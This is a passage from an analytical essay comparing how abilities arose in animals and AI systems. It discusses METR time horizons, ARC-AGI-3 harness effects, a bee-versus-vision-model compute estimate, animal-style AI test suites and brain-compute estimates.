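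Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain on the ECI to mean the same anywhere on the scale, just as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI achieves this, and the flat stretch in METR's data suggests that he has a point. If he is right, the shape of an AI curve depends partly on the units. The order in which abilities appeared is safer to compare, because stretching the axis doesn't change it. But neither the ECI nor the time horizon shows that order, because each reduces a model's performance to one number. A researcher would have to go back to the separate test scores to find it.

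### Abilities that the measures leave out

METR's time horizon mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other areas, METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about 2 minutes.

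The ECI has a similar gap. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good at its speciality. A program that only steers a drone would probably never take four of the benchmarks. This matters a lot for a comparison with animals, because steering towards food and finding the way home come early in Bennett's sequence, and neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures much that is comparable.

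Both measures also favour work that a computer can mark. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times those Google reports. A large gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions.

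### Thresholds, leaked questions and saturated tests

The choice of pass mark can change the date when AI is credited with an ability by more than a year. Suppose that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubles every four months. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, AI will reach any given task length at 80% reliability two doublings, or eight months, after reaching it at 50%. If the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, the delay is four doublings, or 16 months.

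The choice of pass mark can also reverse the order in which abilities appear. Suppose models reach 50% on a memory test in January 2024 and 80% two years later, while on a planning test they reach 50% in June 2024 and 80% by December. Memory comes first with a pass mark of 50%, but planning comes first with a pass mark of 80%. An order based on only one pass mark therefore reflects the choice of mark as much as the models' abilities. Very high pass marks don't solve the problem, because it is hard to measure whether a model has reached them. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, a perfect model scores 99%.

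If a model has seen a test's questions during training, it may recall the answers instead of working them out, which makes an ability seem to appear earlier than it did. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, limits this by keeping some tasks secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it reports record scores only on its private and semi-private sets. Developers can still train for a type of test when its questions are secret. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. This would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

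A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A saturated test still shows when models first passed it, so saturation distorts the order in which abilities appeared much less than it distorts a curve of their growth. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model could do most of the tasks in METR's set at the time, none of which exceeded 30 hours. Adding tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

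### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

A language model can't play a game or edit a file without a *harness*, the software that shows it what is happening, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it can see. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows how much the harness matters. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people needed. People can solve all the games, but frontier models (the most capable at the time) scored under 1% at launch.

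In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

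ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them for a newer model.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

If the pass mark is 90%, GPT-6 Astra counts as having this ability with the adapted harness but not with the standard one. The two results would agree if the pass mark were 48%, OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score, because GPT-6 Astra scored above that with both harnesses.

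ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard harness, which lets people compare companies' models under the same conditions. But the adapted harness is probably a better guide to when an ability first appeared. An animal that fails in one apparatus and succeeds in another has the ability, and the same should apply to a model. The researcher then has to put equal effort into adapting the harness for every model, or the older ones will look less capable than they were.

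Scores also depend on how much reasoning the testers allow. Across reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. That is a small fraction of the working week that METR reports, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

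### A dense record of a few related systems

Unlike biologists, AI researchers have exact release dates and repeated trials, but METR's time horizons go back only to models from 2019. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis covers 26 AI systems, many of them successive versions from the same few companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are closer to three generations of one lineage than to three species. If all three gain one ability before another, that is much weaker evidence of a general rule than the same order in three unrelated lineages. Reader and colleagues corrected for relatedness among primates, and analyses of AI trajectories need the same correction.

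The record also leaves out some models. METR doesn't test every release, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. Developers may publish only their favorable scores, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

Choosing which tasks to track is a harder problem. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. These criteria are sensible for following commercial AI, but they leave out abilities that nobody pays for and abilities that every model already had by the time they were first tested. If a test is introduced late, the ability is also recorded late. Some of the human work also goes unmeasured, and Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, doubt that benchmark curves can settle whether the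 recent acceleration is a change in kind or only the result of more spending.

Research effort distorts the AI record differently from the animal one because it can change the abilities being measured. Watching owl monkeys for longer might reveal that they use tools, but it wouldn't cause them to start using tools. Once an AI benchmark becomes popular, developers train models to do well on it, so the choice of what to measure affects which abilities AI systems gain first.

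## Testing animals and machines on the same task

Animals and AI systems have mostly been studied on different tasks. A researcher who compares a macaque's tool use with a model's score on a coding test has to judge that both need the same ability, and neither set of data can confirm it. If an animal and a machine attempt the same task, the researcher can compare their scores without making that judgement. Shared tasks are therefore the strongest basis for comparison, but few exist because animals and machines differ in their senses, bodies, rewards and prior knowledge. Any of these differences can change a score even when the underlying ability is the same.

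Researchers can partly correct for sensory differences between animals and machines. Popular Science's *Rats beat AI at recognizing obscured objects* describes an Italian team that trained rats to trigger a touch sensor when they identified a target object, and compared them with a neural network. The rats did better, even though the team had processed the network's images to simulate a rat's limited view.

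Rewards are hard to match between animals and machines. A hungry bee works for sugar, while experimenters have to train a program to seek a reward or give it verbal instructions to do so. A bee that lands on the wrong picture may have misidentified it or just lost interest.

Prior knowledge is the most awkward difference. The developers of a machine-learning model control its training data, but nobody knows how much evolution has built into a bee. If evolution sets a brain's starting condition, as Midler and Vazquez describe, an animal that learns from five examples may owe much of its success to evolution. Researchers could choose a task that the species never evolved to do, but then they have no reason to expect its brain to do the task efficiently. A computer can add two six-digit numbers in one operation. A person needs a couple of seconds, and by one estimate a computer would need about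 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to do what a human brain does, so the person's brain uses the equivalent of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. That ratio is almost useless for judging how efficient brains are at the things they evolved to do.

### Bees and a vision model match pictures

Eleni Shor, then an intern at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for a task between these extremes and chose *few-shot image classification*, sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. She thought it artificial enough that bees would know little about the particular categories, and natural enough that they should have some ability to do it. She admits that the theoretical case is not very strong, and she chose the task mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machine-learning models on something like it.

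The bee scores come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then passed through a hole into a second chamber. There it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall. Each picture had a tube beside it, but only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar solution. The first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice.

For three days the bees practised finding an exact copy of the sample, which showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. Each bee earned about 80 rewards. The experimenters then changed the task so that the correct answer was another picture from the same category. Without any training on the new task, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

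The bees had also scored about 60% when looking for exact copies. Matching by category therefore seems to have been no harder for them than matching identical pictures, and something else probably limited both scores. Shor thinks it was eyesight, and estimates from the size of the maze and the resolution of a bee's eye that each picture appeared to the bee at about 20 × 20 pixels.

Calling this learning from one example is a little generous, because the bees had seen the one picture per category many times. They also received rewards during the test, in which each bee made about 28 visits, so they could have kept learning. The experimenters limited this by testing in bouts of two visits, with the original training in between.

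For the machine, Shor chose CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in a hundred categories. Models tested on it usually choose between five categories, whereas the bees chose between four, so she converted the bees' scores. She treated a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one per category, each with the same error rate. Under this assumption, 60% correct with four options becomes about 55% with five. A cruder assumption, that the bee must separately reject each wrong picture, gives 51%, so the choice of conversion matters little.

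Published models scored between about 70% and 90%. Shor chose the one closest to the bees' score, a 2019 model by Lee and colleagues that scored 72.8%. That is still about 18 points above the bees' converted score, but she thought the bees' pictures were somewhat harder because the two kinds of flower looked so similar. The model also received more than twice as many pixels per image. She judged the two performances roughly comparable and then considered how much computation each needed.

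### From neurons to FLOP per image

The brain compute estimate is the FLOP/s a computer would need to reproduce what a bee's brain does, since the brain itself doesn't do floating point arithmetic. Shor took the number of neurons and synapses from research on bees, and the compute needed to simulate each from a 2020 report on the human brain by Joseph Carlsmith. She was very unsure of her assumption that bee neurons resemble human ones in these respects. Some evidence suggests that small animals see changes faster than large ones do, which might mean that their synapses fire more often.

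She published a range for each of the borrowed inputs but worked out only the central result. Carrying her low and high inputs through the same steps gives the following:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| All 10<sup>9</sup> synapses, FLOP/s | 10<sup>8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
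| Deciding when to fire, FLOP/s per neuron | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| All 10<sup>6</sup> neurons, FLOP/s | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| One third of the brain, FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Five seconds of that third, FLOP | 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
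| Bee's FLOP divided by the model's 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 17 | 1,000 | 90,000 |

The low and high columns are extremes because they require every input to be wrong in the same direction. But most of the central estimate comes from the computation needed to determine when a neuron fires, and that input alone varies by a factor of 10,000.

The last steps of the bee estimate rest on Shor's own judgement. She counted a third of the brain because the *mushroom bodies*, which she understood to handle much of the bee's learning and visual processing, contain about a third of its neurons. She also guessed that each choice takes five seconds. The original experiment doesn't give this time, but ten bees making two visits each in ten minutes works out at 30 seconds a visit, and the choice itself must have taken less. If a bee needs only one second, the central ratio falls from 1,000 to 200.

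Shor didn't have a published figure for the vision model either. She started from ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that needs about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP for an image of 112 × 112 pixels. The model she had chosen has 12 layers and takes smaller images, so she scaled the figure down in proportion to the layers and the pixels:

5 × 10<sup>8</sup> × (12/18) × (32/112)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP

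Shor's formula has 122 where it should have 112, which is how she got 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Correcting it lowers the central ratio only to about 750. The scaling rule is a bigger worry because it leaves out the width of the layers. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so a wide 12-layer network can easily need more arithmetic than a narrow 18-layer one. Shor thought a direct calculation from the network's design would probably be more accurate, but she didn't know how to do one. If her figure for the model is too low, the bee looks less efficient than it is.

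### How much of the mushroom bodies does the work?

Shor counted all of the bee's mushroom bodies when estimating how much computation it used. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the account guicost posted the study, objected that only a small part of the brain's visual system probably does this task, while a vision model generally uses all its parameters. A bee that had to do nothing else to survive would probably have evolved a way of doing the task with far less computation.

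Carlsmith had guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. Shor suggests borrowing those percentages for the bee's mushroom bodies, though she didn't build them into her headline figure. Doing so changes the ratio of the bee's FLOP to the model's a great deal:

| Share of mushroom bodies used | Low inputs | Central inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
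| 10% | 1.7 | 100 | 9,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.05 | 3 | 270 |

At 10%, the central estimate makes the model 100 times more efficient than the bee. At 0.3%, the model is only 3 times more efficient, a negligible difference given the other uncertainties. Combining 0.3% with the low inputs makes the bee 20 times more efficient than the model. Shor writes that bees are about ten times less efficient even on Carlsmith's lowest estimates, but she doesn't show the calculation, and her own central figures don't give that result at 0.3%.

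A more recent simulation suggests that a small share is plausible. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, built a network that imitates how bees scan a pattern as they fly past it. The simulated eye takes five overlapping snapshots of 75 × 75 pixels. The signals pass through three layers of 625, 250 and 50 neurons, and then to a simplified mushroom body. Its single output neuron indicates whether the simulated bee accepts or rejects the pattern. The first layers learn without rewards from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes, and only the mushroom body learns which pattern to prefer.

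The network learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, two mirrored spirals from each other, and one human face from another. When MaBouDi and colleagues cut the last visual layer from 50 neurons to 36, the network still did better than chance on all three kinds of task. With 16 neurons, it could no longer recognise faces.

The three layers contain 925 neurons, or about 0.1% of the million in a bee's brain. Shor's central estimate averages 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so 925 neurons would use about 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP in five seconds, only three times her figure for the vision model. This is too low for a real bee because it leaves out the light-detecting cells and the neurons of the mushroom body, and because choosing between two patterns is easier than matching one of four natural categories. The network also failed at a task that bees can do, which depends on how lines at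 different angles are arranged across the four quarters of a pattern. The simulation makes 0.3% look less implausible, but it doesn't show what share of their brains the bees in the maze were using.

The simulation also raises doubts about treating a bee's view as a single 20 × 20 picture. The simulated bees' scores depended heavily on how they moved. They chose correctly 60% of the time without moving, about the same when they scanned the whole pattern, and at least 96% of the time when they scanned only its lower half at a bee's normal speed. From more than 10 centimetres away, they couldn't tell the patterns apart. A bee's accuracy may therefore depend as much on whether the maze lets it get close and scan as on how much computation its brain can do. The vision model receives a still image, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how it moves.

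### A specialised model against a general animal

Even a perfect estimate of the bee's computation wouldn't account for the difference between what the bee and the model have to do. A bee also has to fly, navigate, find flowers and get home. Lee and colleagues' model only classifies images, and they optimized it to do so from few examples. Shor thinks this difference is probably the largest bias against bees in her comparison, and she didn't know how to adjust for it.

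Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the study for his *Alignment Newsletter*, gave three reasons to think the factor of 1,000 is too high. Bees also use their eyesight to detect movement and judge depth, among other things. They can probably classify a wider variety of images than the model can. And perhaps they can recognise the right picture 90% of the time but go to it only 60% of the time, because sometimes they want to do something else. Another commenter doubted the second reason, recalling that bees were surprisingly bad at abstract shapes. The reply cited a 1996 experiment in which bees sorted abstract symbols by symmetry with about 85% accuracy.

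Shor reports that bees also need orders of magnitude fewer examples to learn than machine-learning models do, although evolution may have given them a head start. Her FLOP figures count only the computation used to make a choice, not the computation that trained the model or the evolution and earlier learning that prepared the bee. Shor suspects that what a bee learns during its life is more like what a language model such as GPT-3 picks up from its prompt than like training. If so, a fairer test would give the model no special training on the task.

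Other objections suggest instead that the vision model used more computation than the task required. One reader pointed out that engineers can cut a network's computation by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or skipping connections whose strength is close to zero. The vision model was also more accurate than the bees, so matching their score would presumably have taken less computation.

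Shor used the factor of 1,000 to adjust Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's 2020 draft report had based the forecast partly on estimates of the human brain's computing power. If machines need 1,000 times less computation than bees for the same performance, they might also need 1,000 times less than people. Dividing Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, by 1,000 gives 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for transformative AI, compared with Cotra's central estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>. Putting this lower estimate into Cotra's model moved its median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035.

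Shor was very uncertain about her result and advised readers to move the forecast only to 2045. Shah reached about the same date by different reasoning. In what he called a wild guess, he estimated that transformative AI would need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less. He was not correcting the figure for bees. He reasoned in part that transformative work probably requires a fairly broad understanding of the world, so an AI that could do it would have less of the advantage that a specialised image classifier has over a bee.

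These dates have passed and the 2019 vision model is outdated, but the comparison still shows how uncertain such estimates are. Shor took the result as mild support for forecasting from brains, because a gap of 1,000 isn't large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. That is reasonable, but the range ran from 17 to 90,000 even without considering what share of the mushroom bodies is involved, so the method would have passed this test with almost any result. Testing one animal on one task also gives only a single data point, which can't show the order in which abilities appear or how fast they improve.

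McCaslin may have tried something broader in the drafts that Habryka mentioned. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that she planned to publish them soon, but didn't describe her method or give any numbers. No published version is easy to find, though one may exist.

### Test sets built for animals and machines

Shor had to make two existing experiments comparable. Other researchers start with tests from animal laboratories and build versions that a machine can take. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced the best-known of these, a three-dimensional virtual arena in which a program has to find food-like rewards and avoid harmful objects. Its designers began with simple tasks that many animals can solve. They hoped the platform would help to separate abilities that occur together in animals but can occur separately in AI. This matters for comparing trajectories because a machine that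 passes a test of one ability may lack others that accompany it in animals.

A 2020 competition used the arena for 900 tasks, which the organizers at first kept hidden from entrants. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the tasks covered ten categories of animal cognition, and even the best programs did significantly worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and judging numbers. These results are for programs from 2020 and don't show the limits of current ones.

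*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger version. One of its tests covers *object permanence*, the ability to keep track of something that has gone out of sight. The program can't move while a green ball, its reward, drops behind a blue wall. It then has to find the ball. Psychologists have given similar tests to infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot. The library now has more than 12,000 object permanence tasks, so a researcher can vary the walls, distances and timing to check whether a program is relying on a shortcut.

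The arena handles some of the mismatches better than Shor's comparison could. Its player is a small figure with simple controls, and a child and a program can face the same task with the same pass mark. But the animals in the comparison usually took a physical version of the test, with real cups and food. Voudouris and colleagues kept the controls simple partly so that primates could play too. They also cite APExplorer 3D, a separate virtual environment in which researchers had tested primates, but no programs, on navigation and short-term memory. Testing animals and programs in the same virtual arena would remove much of the matching problem, at least for animals that can use a screen.

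More recently, Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, gave language models nine classic laboratory tests for rodents, presented as small worlds drawn with text characters. In the *radial arm maze*, which requires working memory, four of the eight arms contain food, and the animal has to collect it all without re-entering an arm. Other tests measure whether the subject can learn to press the right lever, or to leave a compartment when a signal warns of a shock. The models received the same general instructions for every test and had to work out the goal from the rewards.

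| Subject | Average success on all nine tests | Radial arm maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 38.0% | not given here |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% | 10% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 100% |

The table can't show that language models overtook mice and rats in 2026. Bugaud derived the rodents' scores from published learning curves, which other researchers had measured under different rules, and he presents them as approximate reference points. For the models, he reports the best result from three ways of drawing each test. This inflates the leading models' scores, because they had only ten attempts per drawing. A model with a true success rate of 70% on all three drawings would get a best score of about 82% on average, and that 12-point gain from luck is larger than Opus 4.7's 8-point lead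 over the rodents.

Some of the tests also change when they are converted to text. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a platform that it can't see, and uses landmarks to learn where the platform is. The default text version shows the whole pool from above, with a symbol marking the platform. The model still has to learn that the symbol matters, but a simple program that heads for the symbol succeeds every time. A language model also starts with more information about the task than a mouse does. Its instructions describe the task as a behavioural experiment and direct it to maximize reward and keep track of its position. It has probably also read descriptions of these mazes during training.

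The interface mattered about as much as it did for ARC-AGI-3. The success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 20% to 57%, depending on how many past moves the model could see and how many moves it had to choose at once. Bugaud concludes that the scores measure the model and its interface together.

The pattern across tests is more informative than the averages. Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded at lever pressing 98% of the time and never solved the radial arm maze, while Opus 4.7 solved it in all ten attempts with its best drawing. This gives a rough order for machines, with learning from simple rewards coming before keeping track of a series of choices. The rodents can do both, so they can't show which came first in evolution. To find out, researchers would need to give the same tests, adapted so they don't require paws, to animals from branches that split off earlier, such as fish.

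*CogGym* (2026) offers a way to organize such work, although its subjects so far are people and AI models. It converts experiments from more than 30 laboratories into one standard format, so that researchers can give a model the same experiment that people took and recruit new participants online. Besides counting right answers, it measures how closely models' responses match people's, including how uncertain they are and how much their answers vary. The bee study would have benefited from this, because bees and a vision model that both score 60% may make different mistakes. If the bees mostly confuse the two flowers while the model confuses stems with landscapes, the equal scores are weak evidence of a shared ability.

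## Estimating neurons, computation, selection pressure and research effort

Shared tasks provide scores for animals and AI systems. To compare the shapes of the two trajectories, researchers also have to plot those scores against a scaling variable, and the variable used for animals has to correspond to the one used for AI. McCaslin's lists suggest three pairings: neurons or synapses with model size, computation with training compute, and selection pressure with research effort.

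If ability follows a power law, then score = a × X<sup>b</sup>, where X is the scaling variable and b is the *scaling exponent*. On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope b. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in X raises the score tenfold. Two trajectories have the same shape in this sense if their exponents match, so the comparison can be no more accurate than the estimates of X.

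### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Neuron counts are the best animal measurement. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and count a sample. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* reports counts made this way for 107 reptile species and 37 bird species, and adds published figures for a total of 251 species. All are reptiles, birds or mammals, so the data are little help for a comparison that runs from plants to bees.

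How species rank also depends on which part of the brain one counts. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but only about a third as many in the cerebral cortex, because most of its neurons are in the cerebellum at the back of the brain.

Researchers who relate neurons to cognition usually count those in the *pallium*, the outer part of the forebrain, which includes the mammalian cortex. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* calls the number of neurons there the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity across vertebrates. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, accept the correlation but consider it too noisy to predict what a particular species can do. They know of only one analysis that used measured neuron counts and also accounted for how closely the species were related.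 It found that the counts predict how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding, but it did not use laboratory tests. So there is no trustworthy figure for how well neuron counts predict test scores across a wide range of species.

Evidence from within species is mixed on whether larger brains or more neurons increase intelligence. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on some tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no benefit from having more neurons. In humans the effect seems to be moderate and to differ between the sexes.

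Neuron counts are also hard to separate from body size. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, about 90% among primates and 60% among birds. A plot of ability against neuron count is therefore largely a plot of ability against body size. Researchers who use neuron counts should also plot ability against body mass, because if body mass fits the scores equally well, the neuron counts add little.

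Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea that any single number could represent an animal's intelligence. They compare it to judging engines by size, which may predict acceleration among cars but is less informative about how engines work once the comparison includes aircraft. They also note that some infants who fail a test of object permanence pass it when experimenters add weights to their arms, which doesn't change the number of neurons. Their argument seems to me decisive against a single line running from worms to people, but weaker against a line for one task within a group of similar animals.

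Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, argue that the important differences between vertebrate brains are architectural, so that nobody could get a primate brain by adding neurons to a rodent one. They propose four levels, named after rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins), each with its own way of passing feedback around the brain. Part of their evidence is behavioural. When the psychologist M. E. Bitterman repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward, rats got better at adjusting and fish did not. The rest is mostly anatomical:

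- The brain's long-distance wiring grows much more slowly with neuron number in primates than in rodents, with exponents of about 1.1 and 2.0.
- In nine of ten mammal species, larger neurons have more densely packed ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals. Humans are the exception.
- Cetaceans lack the layer of cortex that receives most incoming signals in land mammals.

The anatomical evidence is more convincing than the conclusions about ability drawn from it. Werbos and Wack write that rodents learn only from their own experience, yet rats are well known for picking up food preferences from one another. They also write that pilot whales have 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, about twice the human number. The minke whale study found roughly 3 billion cortical neurons, about a third of the 8 to 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans. Pilot and minke whales are different species,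 but Caspar and colleagues think the older whale counts may be far too high, and they have withdrawn an argument that relied on those counts.

Differences in architecture can distort estimates of the exponent relating ability to neuron count. Suppose that ability rises with an exponent of 0.3 among both rodents and primates, but that primates score three times higher at any given neuron count. If the average primate in the sample has 100 times as many neurons as the average rodent, a line through the two averages on a log-log plot has a slope of about 0.54, although the slope within each group is 0.3. Researchers should therefore fit each group separately, and do the same for AI models with different designs.

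Model size is easy to measure when developers release a model's parameters, but many companies don't disclose the size. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so researchers have to decide whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones.

Some evidence suggests that a synapse and a parameter can store similar amounts of information. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, notes that some new chips store each parameter as one of just 16 values, and that synapses also seem to have a limited number of strengths, although researchers dispute how many. But synapses are much harder to count than neurons, so *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* uses neuron number as the most practical proxy for cognitive ability. It also lists connections, packing density and signal speed among the other factors that matter.

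Using neurons instead of synapses can change the exponent a little. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, while a person has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. From bee to person, neurons increase by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> and synapses by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>. An exponent of 0.5 measured against neurons would therefore be between 0.42 and 0.5 measured against synapses. This error is tolerable, and pairing synapses with parameters is probably the most defensible of the three pairings.

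### What a brain compute estimate measures

Computation has the advantage that brains and AI models seem to share a unit, although the figure for a brain is only an estimate of what a computer would need to match it. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares this to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough without knowing the smallest number that would work, and no number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel.

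Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. The human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Working out when neurons fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which gives the same range. He thinks learning would probably fit within that range too, and that other signalling, such as slow chemical signals, wouldn't add much.

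He checked the result in other ways:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional, simple retina estimate | Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional, detailed retina models | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
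| Functional, visual cortex | Networks that classify images | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Communication | Signalling capacity compared with supercomputers | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Limit | Most FLOP/s physically possible on 20 watts | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that this requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. His methods are less independent than they look, because they all depend on the same limited understanding of how the brain processes information. He describes his inputs for the visual cortex as "very made-up".

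### Computation over a lifetime

Training compute can be compared with the computation a brain performs over a lifetime. A human brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs the equivalent of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation rate gives a total of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over the same period.

In 2022 a forecaster used this pairing to put brains and neural networks on one list, and argued that ability is roughly proportional to the total. Some of the entries were:

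| System | Lifetime or training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Program that learned Atari games | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Honeybee | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Lizard | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Cat | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Raven | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Program that learned Minecraft | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
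| GPT-3 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Human | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The bee figure agrees fairly well with Shor's central estimate of the bee's brain, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> over a six-week life. The order within each kind of system also looks right, but this is weak evidence. Animals with larger brains tend to live longer, so almost any measure of size would put a worm, a bee, a cat and a person in that order. The interesting claims compare animals with networks, such as the one that places the Minecraft program near the cat and the raven. These depend on the forecaster's own judgement of how capable each system was, since nobody had given a cat and the Minecraft program the same test.

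GPT-4 was a better test a year later. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice the list's figure for a human, yet its 50% time horizon was only about four minutes. This doesn't quite refute the list, because the forecaster allowed for an error of about a factor of ten and expected that human-level AI might need new algorithms. But a theory that allows for both can't predict when an ability will arrive to within several years.

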